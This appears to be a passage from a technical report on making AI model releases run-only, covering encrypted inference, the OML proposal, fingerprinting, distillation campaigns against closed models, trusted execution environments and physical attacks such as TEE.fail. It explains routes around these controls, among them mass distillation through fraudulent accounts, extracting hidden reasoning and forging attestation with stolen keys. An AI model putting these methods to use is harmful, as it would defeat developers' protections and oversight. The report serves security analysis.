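A run-only release would need more computation, because the weights would be encrypted too. The 2021 paper on encrypted deep learning predicted that this would make operations about ten times slower. In Fan and colleagues' system, multiplying by the weights takes about half the running time. If only that half became ten times slower, an H100 would need roughly half an hour to process the 128-token prompt.

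Storage would be another obstacle. With the encryption settings in *Cachemir*, one ciphertext holds 32,768 numbers and takes up to 29 megabytes, or nearly 900 bytes per number. At that size, the encrypted weights of Llama-3-8B would fill about 7 terabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes in the usual format. Encrypting the weights with smaller settings could make the file several times smaller, but it would still be far larger than the memory of any single graphics processor in the table.

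## The OML proposal and what a perfect black box would still allow

A developer who encrypts a model's weights has to approve every answer by decrypting it. In *OML*, Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024) made this kind of approval a goal in itself and asked which techniques could achieve it. OML stands for open-access, monetizable and loyal. Anyone can download an OML model and run it locally, but the owner can charge for each use, and the model works well only for uses the owner has approved.

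The team came from the Sentient Foundation, Princeton, the University of Washington and the University of Illinois. Sentient has a commercial interest in the idea. Zerui Cheng's slides for a talk, also titled *OML* (2025), describe the work as originally a white paper for "the Crypto-AI startup Sentient". That paper, by Cheng, Contente and colleagues, proposes a blockchain system through which users would pay the people who build models.

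### A token for every input

The owner converts a model M into a protected version, M_oml, which takes a prompt x and a permission token p. The user computes h(x), a short code derived from the prompt, and sends it to the owner. If the owner approves, it returns the token p = σ(h(x), k), which works only for that prompt. Here k is the owner's secret key, and σ could be a digital signature.

The definition uses a measure d of how far apart two answers are, and sets three conditions:

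- With the right token, the answer of M_oml differs from that of M by at most ε_utility.
- With any other token, it differs by more than ε_robust, which is larger than ε_utility.
- Running M_oml takes at most 1 + ε_overhead times as long as running M.

For example, a protected version of the mail filter would return the scores 3 and 2 for the message (1, 2) if the user supplied that message's token, and noise if they supplied another message's token.

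If h(x) hides the prompt, the owner can charge for a use without reading the customer's data. But the owner then can't refuse a harmful request, because it doesn't know what the request is.

OML and a run-only release have different goals. Tokens control when a model runs, not whether anyone can change it, and Cheng's slides list fine-tuning among the freedoms that users of an open model should have. OML is still relevant because the model's owner faces the same problem of keeping control of a program that someone else can take apart.

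### Two security games

Cheng and colleagues define security with two games. In both, the attacker has white-box access to M_oml and can obtain authorised answers to N prompts.

In the extraction game, the attacker must then produce a stand-alone model that needs no tokens. A referee draws a new prompt, and the attacker wins if the stand-alone model's answer is within ε_utility of M's. In the forgery game, the attacker sees a new prompt and must produce a token that makes M_oml answer it well. A scheme is secure if no attacker with limited running time has more than a small probability of winning either game.

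The extraction game covers some fine-tuned models. A stand-alone copy with its safeguards removed would answer most ordinary prompts as before, so an attacker who made one would usually win. But an attacker who changes how M_oml behaves and leaves the token check in place wins neither game, even though a run-only release is supposed to prevent such changes.

In the obvious design, the program checks the token's signature, runs M if the signature is valid, and otherwise returns nothing. This design fails the extraction game because an attacker who has the program can find the check and delete it without breaking the signature scheme. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the check must be so entangled with the model's calculations that removing it would be as hard as retraining the model.

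Training a network to check tokens itself doesn't easily solve the problem. A signature is either valid or invalid, so a nearly correct token gives gradient descent no signal to learn from. According to Cheng's slides, a network could learn a check that varies smoothly, but attackers could then counterfeit its tokens.

### What two of the theorems prove

The paper's first theorem rules out perfect security against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorised queries. If there are finitely many possible inputs, the attacker can query every one and store the outputs in a table. If there are infinitely many, the attacker can query random inputs and fit a model to the outputs, and the model's error shrinks towards zero as the number of queries grows.

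This limit is very weak in practice. A mail filter that counts up to nine links and nine exclamation marks has only 100 possible inputs, but a language model has more than 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens (pieces of words).

The second, more encouraging theorem states that OML is possible if indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exists for the kind of model in question and nobody can forge the owner's signatures. The owner writes the simple program that checks the signature, adds a branch that returns noise if the check fails, and obfuscates the whole program.

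The argument against forgery is straightforward. Obfuscation doesn't change what the program computes, so an attacker who gets a good answer to a new prompt must have supplied a valid signature. (The function h must also give different prompts different codes, or one token could serve for two prompts.)

Cheng and colleagues' argument against extraction has a gap. They compare the simple program with an entangled one that computes the same function, and reason that an attack that removes the check from the obfuscated simple program would also work on the obfuscated entangled one, which would contradict iO. But iO implies that the attack works equally well on both. That is a contradiction only if the entangled program has already been shown to resist the attack, and the paper doesn't show this. As with fine-tuning, iO protects the model as well as any program of the same size that computes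 the same function would, and nobody knows how well that is.

### How many answers are enough to copy a model?

The third theorem concerns an attacker who never looks inside the model and only learns from authorised answers. It says that such an attacker succeeds once the number of answers N satisfies

N ≥ C × (d + log(1/δ)) / ε².

Here ε is the average squared error the attacker will accept, with answers scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and δ is the chance of failure. The number d is no longer a distance but the pseudo-dimension, which measures how flexible a family of models is. For a weighted sum of inputs, it equals the number of weights. C is a constant the paper doesn't specify. The theorem assumes that the attacker knows a family of models that includes M, receives answers to random prompts, and picks the model in the family that best fits those answers.

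The mail filter's spam score has two weights, so d is 2. With a 5% chance of failure, log(1/δ) is about 3. If C is 1 and the attacker accepts an error of 0.1, N is (2 + 3)/0.1² = 500 answers. For an error of 0.01, N is 50,000.

Cheng and colleagues correctly infer that an owner must cap the number of authorised answers below a threshold of this form, but staying below it doesn't make the model safe. Answers to any two messages are enough to copy the spam score exactly, unless one message is a multiple of the other. An owner who allowed 400 answers would be under the limit of 500 but would have lost the weights after the second. The theorem proves only that one kind of learner succeeds above the threshold, and other learners may need far fewer answers. For yes-or-no answers, the paper gives a threshold that grows roughly with 1/ε instead of 1/ε², which comes to about 76 answers with the same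 numbers.

The formula is even less informative about language models. If d were 8 billion, the number of weights in a small language model, an error of 0.1 would require 800 billion answers. The copying campaigns described below used millions. Their operators started with models that could already write and reason, and they didn't need to match the original on every prompt. But the theorem also ignores the computation needed to find the best-fitting model, which could be enormous for a large network.

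### Five ways to build it

Cheng and colleagues compare five constructions, which they rate as follows:

| Construction | Control over use | Resistance to white-box attacks | Overhead | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software obfuscation | Partial, in advance | Low | Negligible | Obscurity |
| Secure hardware | Strong, in advance | Strong | Moderate | Trust in the chip maker |
| Encryption | Strong, in advance | Strong | Very high | No extra trust |
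| "Melange", a mixture of these | Strong, in advance | Partial | Depends on the mixture | All of its parts |
| OML 1.0 | After the fact | Partial | Low | Financial penalties |

Software obfuscation here means ordinary code scrambling, which has no security proof. Cheng and colleagues expect a dedicated team to break it eventually.

The "strong" rating for encryption needs a qualification because the OML proposal's fully homomorphic encryption design makes it optional for users to prove that an output came from the original model. Without that proof, the owner can't safely decrypt anything.

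### Catching cheats afterwards

OML 1.0 is the version the team built and tested, and Cheng's slides describe it as OML "without Loyalty". It is designed to catch people after they use the model without permission, which the paper calls "next-day security", but it doesn't prevent that use.

Before releasing the model, the owner fine-tunes it to give secret responses to secret questions. These question-response pairs are called fingerprints. A company that wants to host the model receives the weights, signs a licence, deposits money as collateral and promises to report every use. Inspectors posing as ordinary customers send the secret questions to public AI services. If a service gives the secret response and the host has no record of permission for that query, the host loses some or all of its deposit. Each host gets different fingerprints, so the owner can tell whose copy leaked.

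If a host fails to report a share α of its queries, n fingerprint questions detect this with probability 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ. With 50 questions, the chance of detection is 99.5% if the host hides 10% of its queries and about 39% if it hides 1%.

The paper reports that a model with about 7 billion weights can hold around 1,000 fingerprints and still perform almost as well as before. Cheng's slides report 24,576 fingerprints in Llama-3.1-8B with no measurable loss of performance. In tests with up to about 2,000 fingerprints, at least half survived ordinary fine-tuning. Distilling the model or merging several hosts' copies can weaken or remove the fingerprints.

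OML 1.0 does almost nothing to keep a release run-only. The host can read and fine-tune the weights, and the licence may even allow it. Cheng acknowledges in the slides that the owner can't revoke access and that inspectors won't notice private use, since they can only query services that are open to them. Fines are also imposed only after misuse, which is too late if the misuse was dangerous.

### Changing what a black box does

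Suppose one of the methods in this report worked perfectly, so that a user with the whole program could only submit inputs and read outputs. That user could still change the behaviour of any system built around the model.

The mail filter's owner originally used one step of fine-tuning to make it classify the message (1, 2) as spam. A short program that triples the number of links before passing the message to the filter has the same effect. The filter then receives (3, 2), gives scores of 5 and 6, and classifies the message as spam, although its weights are unchanged.

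Language models offer much more room for this because their prompts can contain instructions, worked examples and documents. A user can also connect the model to a search engine, prompt it to check its answers, or generate 100 answers and use another program to choose the best. These methods can adapt the model to a task without fine-tuning, although they don't change it permanently.

A user can also distill the black box, which produces a new set of weights that they can fine-tune freely.

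### Distillation of closed models in 2025 and 2026

Developers of closed models already give customers only black-box access, so attempts to distill those models indicate what people could still do with a perfectly obfuscated model.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. According to a Taiwanese news report, 台灣產經新聞網's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」* (2026), Anthropic later told two US senators that people linked to Alibaba had made over 28.8 million more exchanges in about six weeks.

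In the joint advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six companies of extracting billions of tokens and call distillation the core of their development strategy. When Anthropic made its first accusations, the newsletter Interconnects estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, a substantial amount, since one training stage of the open model Olmo 3 used 20 billion. But it doubted that distillation was crucial to these companies' abilities. The number of exchanges doesn't show how good the companies' models would have been without them.

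Controlled experiments give a better idea of what a student model learns. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained small open models on 200,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat. It also trained a second network to tell the student's answers from the teacher's, and rewarded the student for answers that this network mistook for the teacher's. A student with 14 billion weights scored 52.1 on a test of everyday chat, against 51.7 for GPT-5-Chat. The student had already scored 50.0 before any distillation, so the test hardly distinguishes the two models, and the final score doesn't show that the student is a complete copy. A smaller student, with 3 billion weights, rose from 45.8 to 48.9, still below GPT-5-Chat.

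*Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (Hasan, 2026) tested whether a judge could still tell teacher and student apart after distillation. Both were open Qwen models, and the judge was a Llama model that saw an answer from each. It identified the teacher about 66% of the time before distillation and 58% afterwards, where guessing would give 50%. The remaining differences appeared mostly in style and formatting, technical questions, and slightly altered prompts.

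A student model learns more when its training data shows how the teacher reached each answer. According to the Chinese news article *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), Anthropic found that a student trained on the full written reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on a programming test, compared with 71.8% for one trained on summaries of that reasoning. A black box could return only the final answer, but one that produced a single token at a time, like the simplest circuits discussed earlier, would show the user all of the reasoning.

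A model's hidden reasoning can leak through its answers. In *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (2026), OpenAI describes operators who obtained protected reasoning by manipulating their interactions with its models. They didn't break any encryption or get into a database, so perfect obfuscation would not have stopped them.

### A local copy has no one watching it

OpenAI could shut that campaign down because it ran the servers. Anthropic estimates in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that its new defences have cut the amount of data that distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. According to 许, these defences include closing tens of thousands of accounts and setting stricter limits for customers who keep trying to extract reasoning. The measures that NSA, CISA and FBI recommend, and the detection and enforcement in OpenAI's newest plan, *Combatting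 adversarial distillation* (2026), also depend on a provider that sees the traffic.

When a run-only copy works offline, the developer can't see the queries sent to it or cut off users by closing their accounts. The developer could still try to make the model's answers less useful for training another model. But *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) finds that the leading methods for doing this also make the model's own performance significantly worse. The paper proposes rewriting the model's reasoning to avoid this problem.

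The main limit on distilling a local copy would be its speed. A machine that writes 1,000 tokens a second can produce 200,000 answers of 500 tokens each in about 28 hours. If the protection made the model 10,000 times slower, roughly the slowdown of the best homomorphic encryption, the same job would take almost 32 years. That slowdown would also hinder distillation, but it would make the model just as slow for everyone else, and distillation would become easier as cryptographers made these methods faster.

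### How far distillation falls short of fine-tuning

Someone with the original weights starts with everything the model can do. The software company Cognition trained Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 further and raised its score on FrontierCode, a programming test, from 30.1% to 42.3% (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, *SWE-1.7*, 2026). Cognition reports that further training also raised the larger Kimi K3's score from 44.2% to 50.0%, within a point of Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5.1 (*Introducing SWE-2*, 2026).

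A distiller needs a capable student model to start with, and the student learns only from the teacher's answers to the prompts the distiller chose. Interconnects calls the benefits of distillation "very jagged" and notes that some teachers unexpectedly make a student worse. It also says that the best models now depend on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its own attempts. Another model's answers can't replace those attempts, so the distiller still has to pay for much of the training.

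A well-funded company can afford these costs. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which Cognition then improved. If they are right, abilities passed from a model that only Anthropic could fine-tune to one that Cognition could fine-tune.

The difference is much larger for a small group that wants to remove a model's safeguards. With published weights, removing them is quick and cheap, and can give access to knowledge that the model had refused to share. With a black box, the group could only distill the model by training another one on its answers. They would first have to trick it into answering, although they could try as often as they liked on a local copy. Anthropic warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so the new model would probably share whatever it did learn. A perfect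 black box would therefore do much more to protect dangerous knowledge that the model refuses to share than to protect skills such as programming, which it demonstrates to every user.

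## Encrypted models on customers' own servers: trusted execution environments

Several companies already offer closed models that run on the customer's own servers and behave much like a black box. These products rely on special hardware instead of advanced cryptography. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated part of a processor whose memory the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The weights arrive encrypted, the TEE decrypts them, and the model can then run at close to its normal speed. This protection depends on the secret keys in the chip staying secret. In October 2025 researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract such keys from the newest Intel and AMD designs with less than $1,000 of equipment.

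### Gemini in the customer's data centre

Google Distributed Cloud puts a version of Google's cloud on servers at the customer's site. Shirodkar (2025), in *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises*, announced that it would include Gemini, Google's leading family of models. Organisations that had to keep their data on site had previously been limited to open models. Some installations stay connected to Google, while others are air-gapped, with no link to outside networks. The air-gapped version is authorised for US government work classified as Secret and Top Secret. In April 2026, Buck reported in *NVIDIA and Google Cloud Collaborate to Advance Agentic and Physical AI* that Gemini was in preview on Google Distributed Cloud, running on Blackwell chips, NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs) for AI.

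Other sellers are doing the same. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists SpaceXAI, which works with Dell, and Deepgram, which sells speech models. In its guide for model sellers, NVIDIA says that TEEs, which the industry sells as "confidential computing", protect both the developer's weights, as an API does, and the customer's data, as open weights do.

*How Model Owners Can Deploy Closed-Weight Models Without Fearing IP Theft* (Gururaj, 2026) cites a Gartner survey in which 68% of organisations said that model owners were reluctant to install closed models on customers' premises. Gururaj works for Fortanix, which sells software to overcome that reluctance.

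### From encrypted file to first answer

NVIDIA's guide uses a confidential virtual machine, which is a complete operating system running inside a TEE. Intel's technology for this is called TDX and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. NVIDIA's GPUs extend the protected area to the chips that do most of a model's arithmetic. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* gives the sequence, which in slightly simplified form is:

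1. The developer encrypts the weights and prepares a signed package containing the operating system and the serving software, the program that loads the model and answers requests. It puts the decryption key in a key-management system, together with the rules for releasing it.
2. The operator of the customer's servers starts the package in a TEE.
3. A verifier sends the TEE a fresh random number. The processor and GPU reply with signed statements that include this number and describe the hardware and software in use. This step is remote attestation.
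4. The verifier compares the statements with a list of approved values. It rejects unexpected software, unapproved hardware settings and disabled security features.
5. If everything matches, a key broker sends the decryption key into the TEE over a secure channel.
6. The serving software decrypts the weights inside protected memory and starts answering requests.

The random number stops the customer from recording a good reply and sending it again later. Each statement identifies software by its measurement, a short code calculated from the program, so changing a single instruction changes the code. The chip signs each statement with its own secret key, and certificates from the manufacturer show that the key is genuine. The developer can therefore check a machine it has never seen, as long as only the chip can sign with that key.

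In NVIDIA's sequence, the key-management system is on the customer's premises. This suits sites with no outside connection, but a second machine in the customer's building then holds the key to the weights, and it must also resist attacks by the customer.

### Why the customer can't retrain it

Fine-tuning a model requires access to either its weights or the signals that pass between its layers, which are enough to train a LoRA add-on. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that TEEs on current servers protect both in the processor's memory, on the GPU, and on the links between chips. NVIDIA also disables the tools engineers normally use to trace GPU activity, because their output could leak protected data.

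If the customer replaced the serving software with a program that trains the model or copies its weights, that program would have a different measurement, so the key broker would not release the key. Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* demonstrates this with simulated hardware. The broker released a placeholder key when the software reported the approved measurement and withheld it when the measurement changed.

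TEE hardware can run training, so only the approved software stops customers from training a protected model. Asad and Grunseid trained two models with about 41 and 43 billion weights inside TEEs, and each training step took 11 to 13% longer than usual with standard settings. A developer can therefore offer controlled tuning, in which the customer supplies examples and the approved software trains the model without showing anyone the new weights. Buck mentions that the Gemini deployment protects customers' fine-tuning data, which suggests that Google allows some tuning of this kind. In its original announcement, however, Google encouraged customers to let Gemini look up information in their documents, and said this would make fine-tuning unnecessary.

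The developer also has to make sure the approved software is safe. Attestation shows which program is running, but not whether it has flaws. As the Agentic AI Foundation points out, if the approved software can export the weights, it can still do so inside a TEE. A bug that lets a user read the program's memory could also expose the weights.

One advantage of TEEs over the mathematical black boxes discussed earlier is that the developer writes the software around the model. That software could include safety filters or a query limit, and removing either would change the measurement.

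Without a query limit, a TEE would hardly slow distillation. One of the models Asad and Grunseid tested on eight protected GPUs generated about 5,700 tokens a second. At that rate, the 200,000 answers of 500 tokens each from the previous section would take about five hours. In NVIDIA's design, the developer sees neither the prompts nor the answers, so it couldn't detect distillation by reading them.

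### Encrypted files and rules for releasing keys

Several formats cover the delivery of the weights, the release of the key, or both. Deep-Lock, an early scheme from 2020, encrypted each weight of a trained network with keys derived from one master key, so the network worked properly only for someone who had that key. Like other encrypted files, the encrypted network had no protection against an authorised user who could read the machine's memory.

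*CryptoTensors* applies the same idea to language models. It encrypts each table of weights with its own key and then encrypts those keys with a master key. The names and dimensions of the tables stay readable, so existing software can still locate them in the file. A signature protects this readable part against changes. The file also contains rules for using the model. The user's own machine checks some of these rules before loading the model, and others determine when a remote key broker releases the master key.

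The remote rules are much stronger, because a user can alter a check that runs on their own machine but not one that runs on someone else's. Neither kind has any effect after decryption, and the paper's threat model covers only attackers who have the file but not the keys. The remote rules can require attestation, so a developer could combine the format with a TEE, but then the TEE, not the format, would protect the weights in memory.

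Encrypting the model file mainly slows loading. With the widely used Transformers software, the 8-billion-weight model Qwen3-8B took 25.6 seconds to load instead of 4.6, and the largest model tested, with 32 billion weights, took 108 seconds instead of 21. Most of the extra time seems to go on copying data, not on decryption. Once loaded, the models ran within about 6% of their usual speed. Encryption added only 178 kilobytes to the largest file.

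The Weight Custody Manifest, which the security company OPAQUE released in September 2026, is designed around TEEs. It identifies a set of weights and lists the software measurements and hardware evidence required to unlock them. The model's builder and a custodian who runs the key broker both sign the document. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes OPAQUE's chief platform officer, Imran Siddique, as saying that the manifest "protects the model from the customer", whereas existing products protect the customer's data.

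The manifest also gives the developer a way to withdraw a copy. Permission to run the model expires unless the TEE renews it at set intervals, and if renewal fails, the TEE must stop answering and erase its key. This scheme needs a clock the customer can't turn back and a way to keep contacting the custodian. Siddique, who also wrote the Agentic AI Foundation's article, warns that a program can record a key as deleted without wiping it from memory.

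The standard is still a developer preview. OPAQUE says it has run the key exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on Intel and AMD servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. All 91 tests in its public suite pass, but Pogorelec notes that they use made-up hardware evidence and skip the GPU's cryptographic checks. The tests cover the logic of the rules, but can't show whether a particular machine will keep the weights secret.

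### How much slower does the model run?

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* claims 98% of normal performance. Other researchers have reached similar figures, but only with carefully configured software.

Each measurement in the table compares the same model with and without protection on the same type of hardware. Wang, Waqas and Smith, of Mozilla's Anonym, tested one H100, an older GPU, in Google's cloud (*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, 2026). Asad and Grunseid tested the newer B200. Their company, Confidential.ai, presumably benefits from low figures, but they used one machine throughout and also published their worst results.

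| Model | GPUs and workload | Throughput lost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | one H100, 10 requests a second | 15% | Wang and colleagues |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | one H100, 5 requests a second | 17% | Wang and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B | one B200, standard software | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Qwen2.5-72B | one B200, modified software | usually about 1% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Nemotron-3-Super (120 billion weights) | one B200, standard software | 2–3% | Asad and Grunseid |
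| MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion) | four B200s, answers of 2,048 tokens | 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | eight B200s, answers of 2,048 tokens | about 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | eight B200s, answers of 256 tokens | 14% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Qwen3.5-397B | eight B200s, prompts of about 4,000 tokens | 11% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Qwen3.5-397B | eight B200s, prompts of about 32,000 tokens | 2% | Asad and Grunseid |

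Wang and colleagues report their two results as gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide by the slower speed. Users also waited 22 to 28% longer for the first word of an answer.

The size of the model explains little of this variation. On a single GPU, most of the delay comes from sending commands over an encrypted channel. When Asad and Grunseid ran a 9-billion-weight model on one B200, each step of generation took 4.51 milliseconds without protection and 6.79 with it. The software sent the GPU about 185 commands per step, and protection added about 12 microseconds to each, for a total of 2.2 milliseconds, almost the whole difference. Software that bundles the commands avoids most of this delay.

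When a model runs on several GPUs, they also have to encrypt the data they send to each other. They exchange most of it while processing the prompt, so a long answer spreads the encryption overhead over more tokens. This is why MiniMax-M2.7 lost 14% of its throughput on short answers and far less on long ones.

These effects are easy to mismeasure. In an early test, Asad and Grunseid measured a 16% loss for a workload that actually loses 2%, because a previous run had left the GPU in a disturbed state. Wang and colleagues did not trace the causes of the slowdown they measured, so it's unclear how much of it better software would remove. Even the largest slowdown in the table is tiny compared with that of homomorphic encryption.

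### The attacks of 2025

Both teams measured speed and assumed the hardware was secure. In 2025 researchers published three physical attacks on it: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD TEEs* reports that the first two worked only on servers with DDR4 memory, an older type. *TEE.fail*, by researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix, also works on DDR5, which the latest servers use.

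The attacker needs physical access to the server and a device that costs less than $1,000 in ordinary electronic parts. Earlier research put the price of such equipment at around $170,000. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, adds that the attacker must take control of the operating system's core, and that the attack takes three minutes. Needing that control makes the attack harder for an intruder in someone else's data centre, but a server's owner normally has it already.

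TEE.fail extracted secret keys from Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, even when SEV-SNP used a newer defence called Ciphertext Hiding. Some were attestation keys, which sign statements about what a machine is running. NVIDIA's GPU protection relies on the processor's TEE, so it failed too. According to SecurityWeek, attackers with the stolen keys could run AI workloads without any TEE protection. TEE.fail showed that such workloads could still pass NVIDIA's attestation.

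This undermines the key-release sequence. The developer sends the decryption key because it has received a signed statement that approved software is running in a genuine TEE. Someone who has the signing key can make that statement about a machine whose memory they can read. Pogorelec makes the same point about the Weight Custody Manifest, where a valid signature looks the same whether it comes from the chip or from a person who has extracted its key. OPAQUE acknowledges the problem and refers its users to the research on physical attacks.

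Intel and AMD published advisories about TEE.fail but said, as they had about the two earlier attacks, that their products are not meant to withstand physical access. SC Media reports that neither company plans to issue a fix.

Researchers have also found weaknesses that can be exploited without opening the server. A timeline by the blog Unmitigated Risk includes CacheWarp, a 2023 attack that used only software to defeat SEV-SNP's protection against tampering, and HyperTheft, which extracted a model's weights in 2024. In February 2025 Google disclosed a flaw in how AMD chips check updates to their internal instructions, which could let an attacker load malicious instructions. Manufacturers can often fix flaws like these with an update, and a key broker can refuse machines that haven't installed it, but this check doesn't help if an attacker can extract keys from a fully updated machine.

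### When the attacker owns the machine

Server TEEs were mainly a product for cloud computing. A hospital that rents a server wants to keep its records from the data centre's operator, other tenants and hackers. Few of these people can touch the hardware, and the data centre's locks, cameras and staff checks make tampering risky. In that setting, a chip maker can reasonably leave protection against physical attacks to the data centre.

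Selling a model for use on the customer's premises reverses the roles. The developer now has a secret to protect from a distance, and the customer has the server in its own building, where it can examine the hardware unobserved for as long as it likes. In a post about its software, NVIDIA calls theft of the weights by the infrastructure's owner the biggest risk for model providers. In its guide for model sellers, it concludes that the design keeps the model safe from the "infrastructure, data owner and platform operator". But the design relies on Intel and AMD processors, and both companies exclude from their security guarantees the kind of physical attack that the server's owner is best placed to carry out.

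TEEs still stop many attackers. A curious employee, a thief with a copy of the disk, or malware on the server would get much less from a TEE than from the phone apps in the first section. Commercial customers also have reasons not to attack. A bank that rents Gemini has signed a contract, can be identified, and could lose a lawsuit and its access to future models. A public run-only release would have to resist anyone who can buy a suitable server, including people whom these penalties wouldn't deter and governments with well-equipped laboratories.

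One successful attack would be enough to leak the weights. The developer can then refuse to trust the affected chip and withhold future keys, but stolen weights that someone posts online are as permanent as published ones, which Özcan and colleagues say have "no undo button". Giving each customer a differently encrypted file doesn't help much, because every file contains the same or nearly the same weights.

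The risk also grows with the number of customers. Suppose each site has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of leaking the weights, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then about 1% with ten sites and 63% with 1,000. The 1 in 1,000 figure is invented, since nobody has good data on the real one, but the calculation shows why a protection that is adequate for a few vetted customers may be inadequate for a public release.

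### Laptops, gaming computers and phones

Most people don't own hardware that can run a model protected in this way. TDX and SEV-SNP are features of server processors. The worked example in NVIDIA's guide uses a professional card, the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, and NVIDIA's GeForce gaming cards don't offer the same protection. Intel used to include SGX, an older kind of TEE, in ordinary desktop and laptop processors, but dropped it from the generations released from 2021 onwards.

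Phones have protected areas, but manufacturers designed them mainly for small jobs such as storing keys and checking fingerprints. A language model needs gigabytes of memory and a fast processor. Some researchers are trying to fit whole models into these areas, while others keep only a small part of the model inside and leave the rest in ordinary memory.

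## A small secure part with the rest of the model in the open

In theory, a very simple protected chip is enough to hide any program. But the designs with a security proof send every step of the calculation through the chip, which makes them far too slow for a large model. Designs for neural networks run most of the calculation on an ordinary GPU, and researchers have broken many of them.

### How a chip gets around the 2001 proof

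The 2001 attack feeds the text of one obfuscated program into another. The second program can't run the first if the first needs answers from a chip that the second can't reach. The user can query the chip but can't open it and copy the missing part into the text. With such a chip, virtual black-box obfuscation, in which users learn only what they could learn by querying the program, is possible for every program.

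*Founding Cryptography on Tamper-Proof Hardware Tokens*, by Goyal, Ishai and colleagues, showed that the chip, which cryptographers call a hardware token, can be extremely simple. The user holds an encrypted circuit made of NAND gates, which output 0 only if both inputs are 1 and can be combined to build any circuit. To evaluate a gate, the user sends its encrypted inputs to the chip. The chip decrypts them, computes the gate's output and returns it encrypted. The user handles every value in the calculation but can read only the final output.

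*HOP*, by Nayak, Fletcher and colleagues, assumes that a secure chip takes 20 clock cycles to process each gate. An 8-billion-weight language model needs about 4 trillion gates per token of text, so a chip running at a billion cycles a second would take about 22 hours per token.

### Programs that run only once

A chip can also limit how often a program runs. *One-Time Programs* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2008) describes programs that work for one input of the user's choice, reveal only the output, and then stop working. Software alone can't do this, because the user could copy the program before running it.

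The design uses a garbled circuit and stores the labels for the user's input in small memory devices, so the developer doesn't have to hand them out. Each device holds both labels for one input bit. When the user enters a bit, the device marks itself as used and outputs the matching label. After that it returns only an error. To run the program on 1011, the user gets one label from each of four devices, and the other four labels can never be read.

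The devices do no computing. The design requires only that nobody can reset the "used" mark and that memory the device never reads doesn't leak. The design also works for programs that run a fixed number of times, so a developer could limit distillation even from a copy that never contacts a server.

For a language model, the package would be enormous. A 1,000-token prompt has about 17,000 bits, and each bit would need its own device. Processing the prompt to produce one token of the answer would take about 4 quadrillion gates, or 256,000 terabytes at 64 bytes per gate. A 2022 blog post, also titled *One-Time Programs*, says there are no real one-time programs because the hardware they require doesn't exist. It describes an attempt to use chips already found in phones and cloud services instead.

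### HOP: a processor that hides what it runs

HOP, from 2017, replaces the simple chip with a complete processor that has a secret key built in. The developer encrypts a program, and the machine's owner keeps the encrypted program in ordinary memory and supplies the inputs. The processor decrypts and runs the program, then returns the output.

The owner could still learn something by watching which memory addresses the processor reads, and when. HOP therefore uses oblivious RAM, which keeps moving data around so that the owner learns nothing from the addresses. It also adds dummy instructions to keep to a fixed schedule, and runs every program for a length of time set in advance. Nayak and colleagues proved that the owner learns only the outputs and this running time.

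Nayak and colleagues built a prototype of HOP on a reprogrammable chip. Simple programs, such as searching and sorting, ran 8 to 76 times slower on it than on an unprotected processor, and the decompression program bzip2 ran 8 and 17 times slower on two test files. HOP is still far faster than obfuscation in software. The researchers put the time for an 80-bit password check at under a millisecond on HOP, compared with about 180 seconds for an implementation of indistinguishability obfuscation (iO).

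A language model would still be impractical on the prototype, because each hidden memory access takes 3,000 cycles and fetches only 64 bytes. Reading 8 billion one-byte weights would take about 80 minutes per token, and they wouldn't fit in the prototype's 4 gigabytes of memory. The security proof doesn't cover attackers who measure the chip's power use or heat, or who cause faults in it. As with server TEEs, the machine's owner is in the best position to try these attacks.

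Neural networks don't need all of HOP's protection, because their architecture is often public and only the weights are secret. In *OBSCURE*, Mercadier, Nguyen and colleagues present a mode that hides a program's constants but not its structure. Their chip needs less than 1.3 kilobytes of working memory, not counting the encryption parts, while HOP has over 512 kilobytes. They tested it on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. But the chip still does all the arithmetic.

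### HardCODE and a circuit with six gates

*HardCODE* (Saha, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) uses a chip for the weaker goal of iO. The chip must store one secret key and resist tampering. The security proof also relies on one-way functions and on assumptions about a scrambling structure found in many ciphers. Researchers have studied this structure widely but have not proved it secure.

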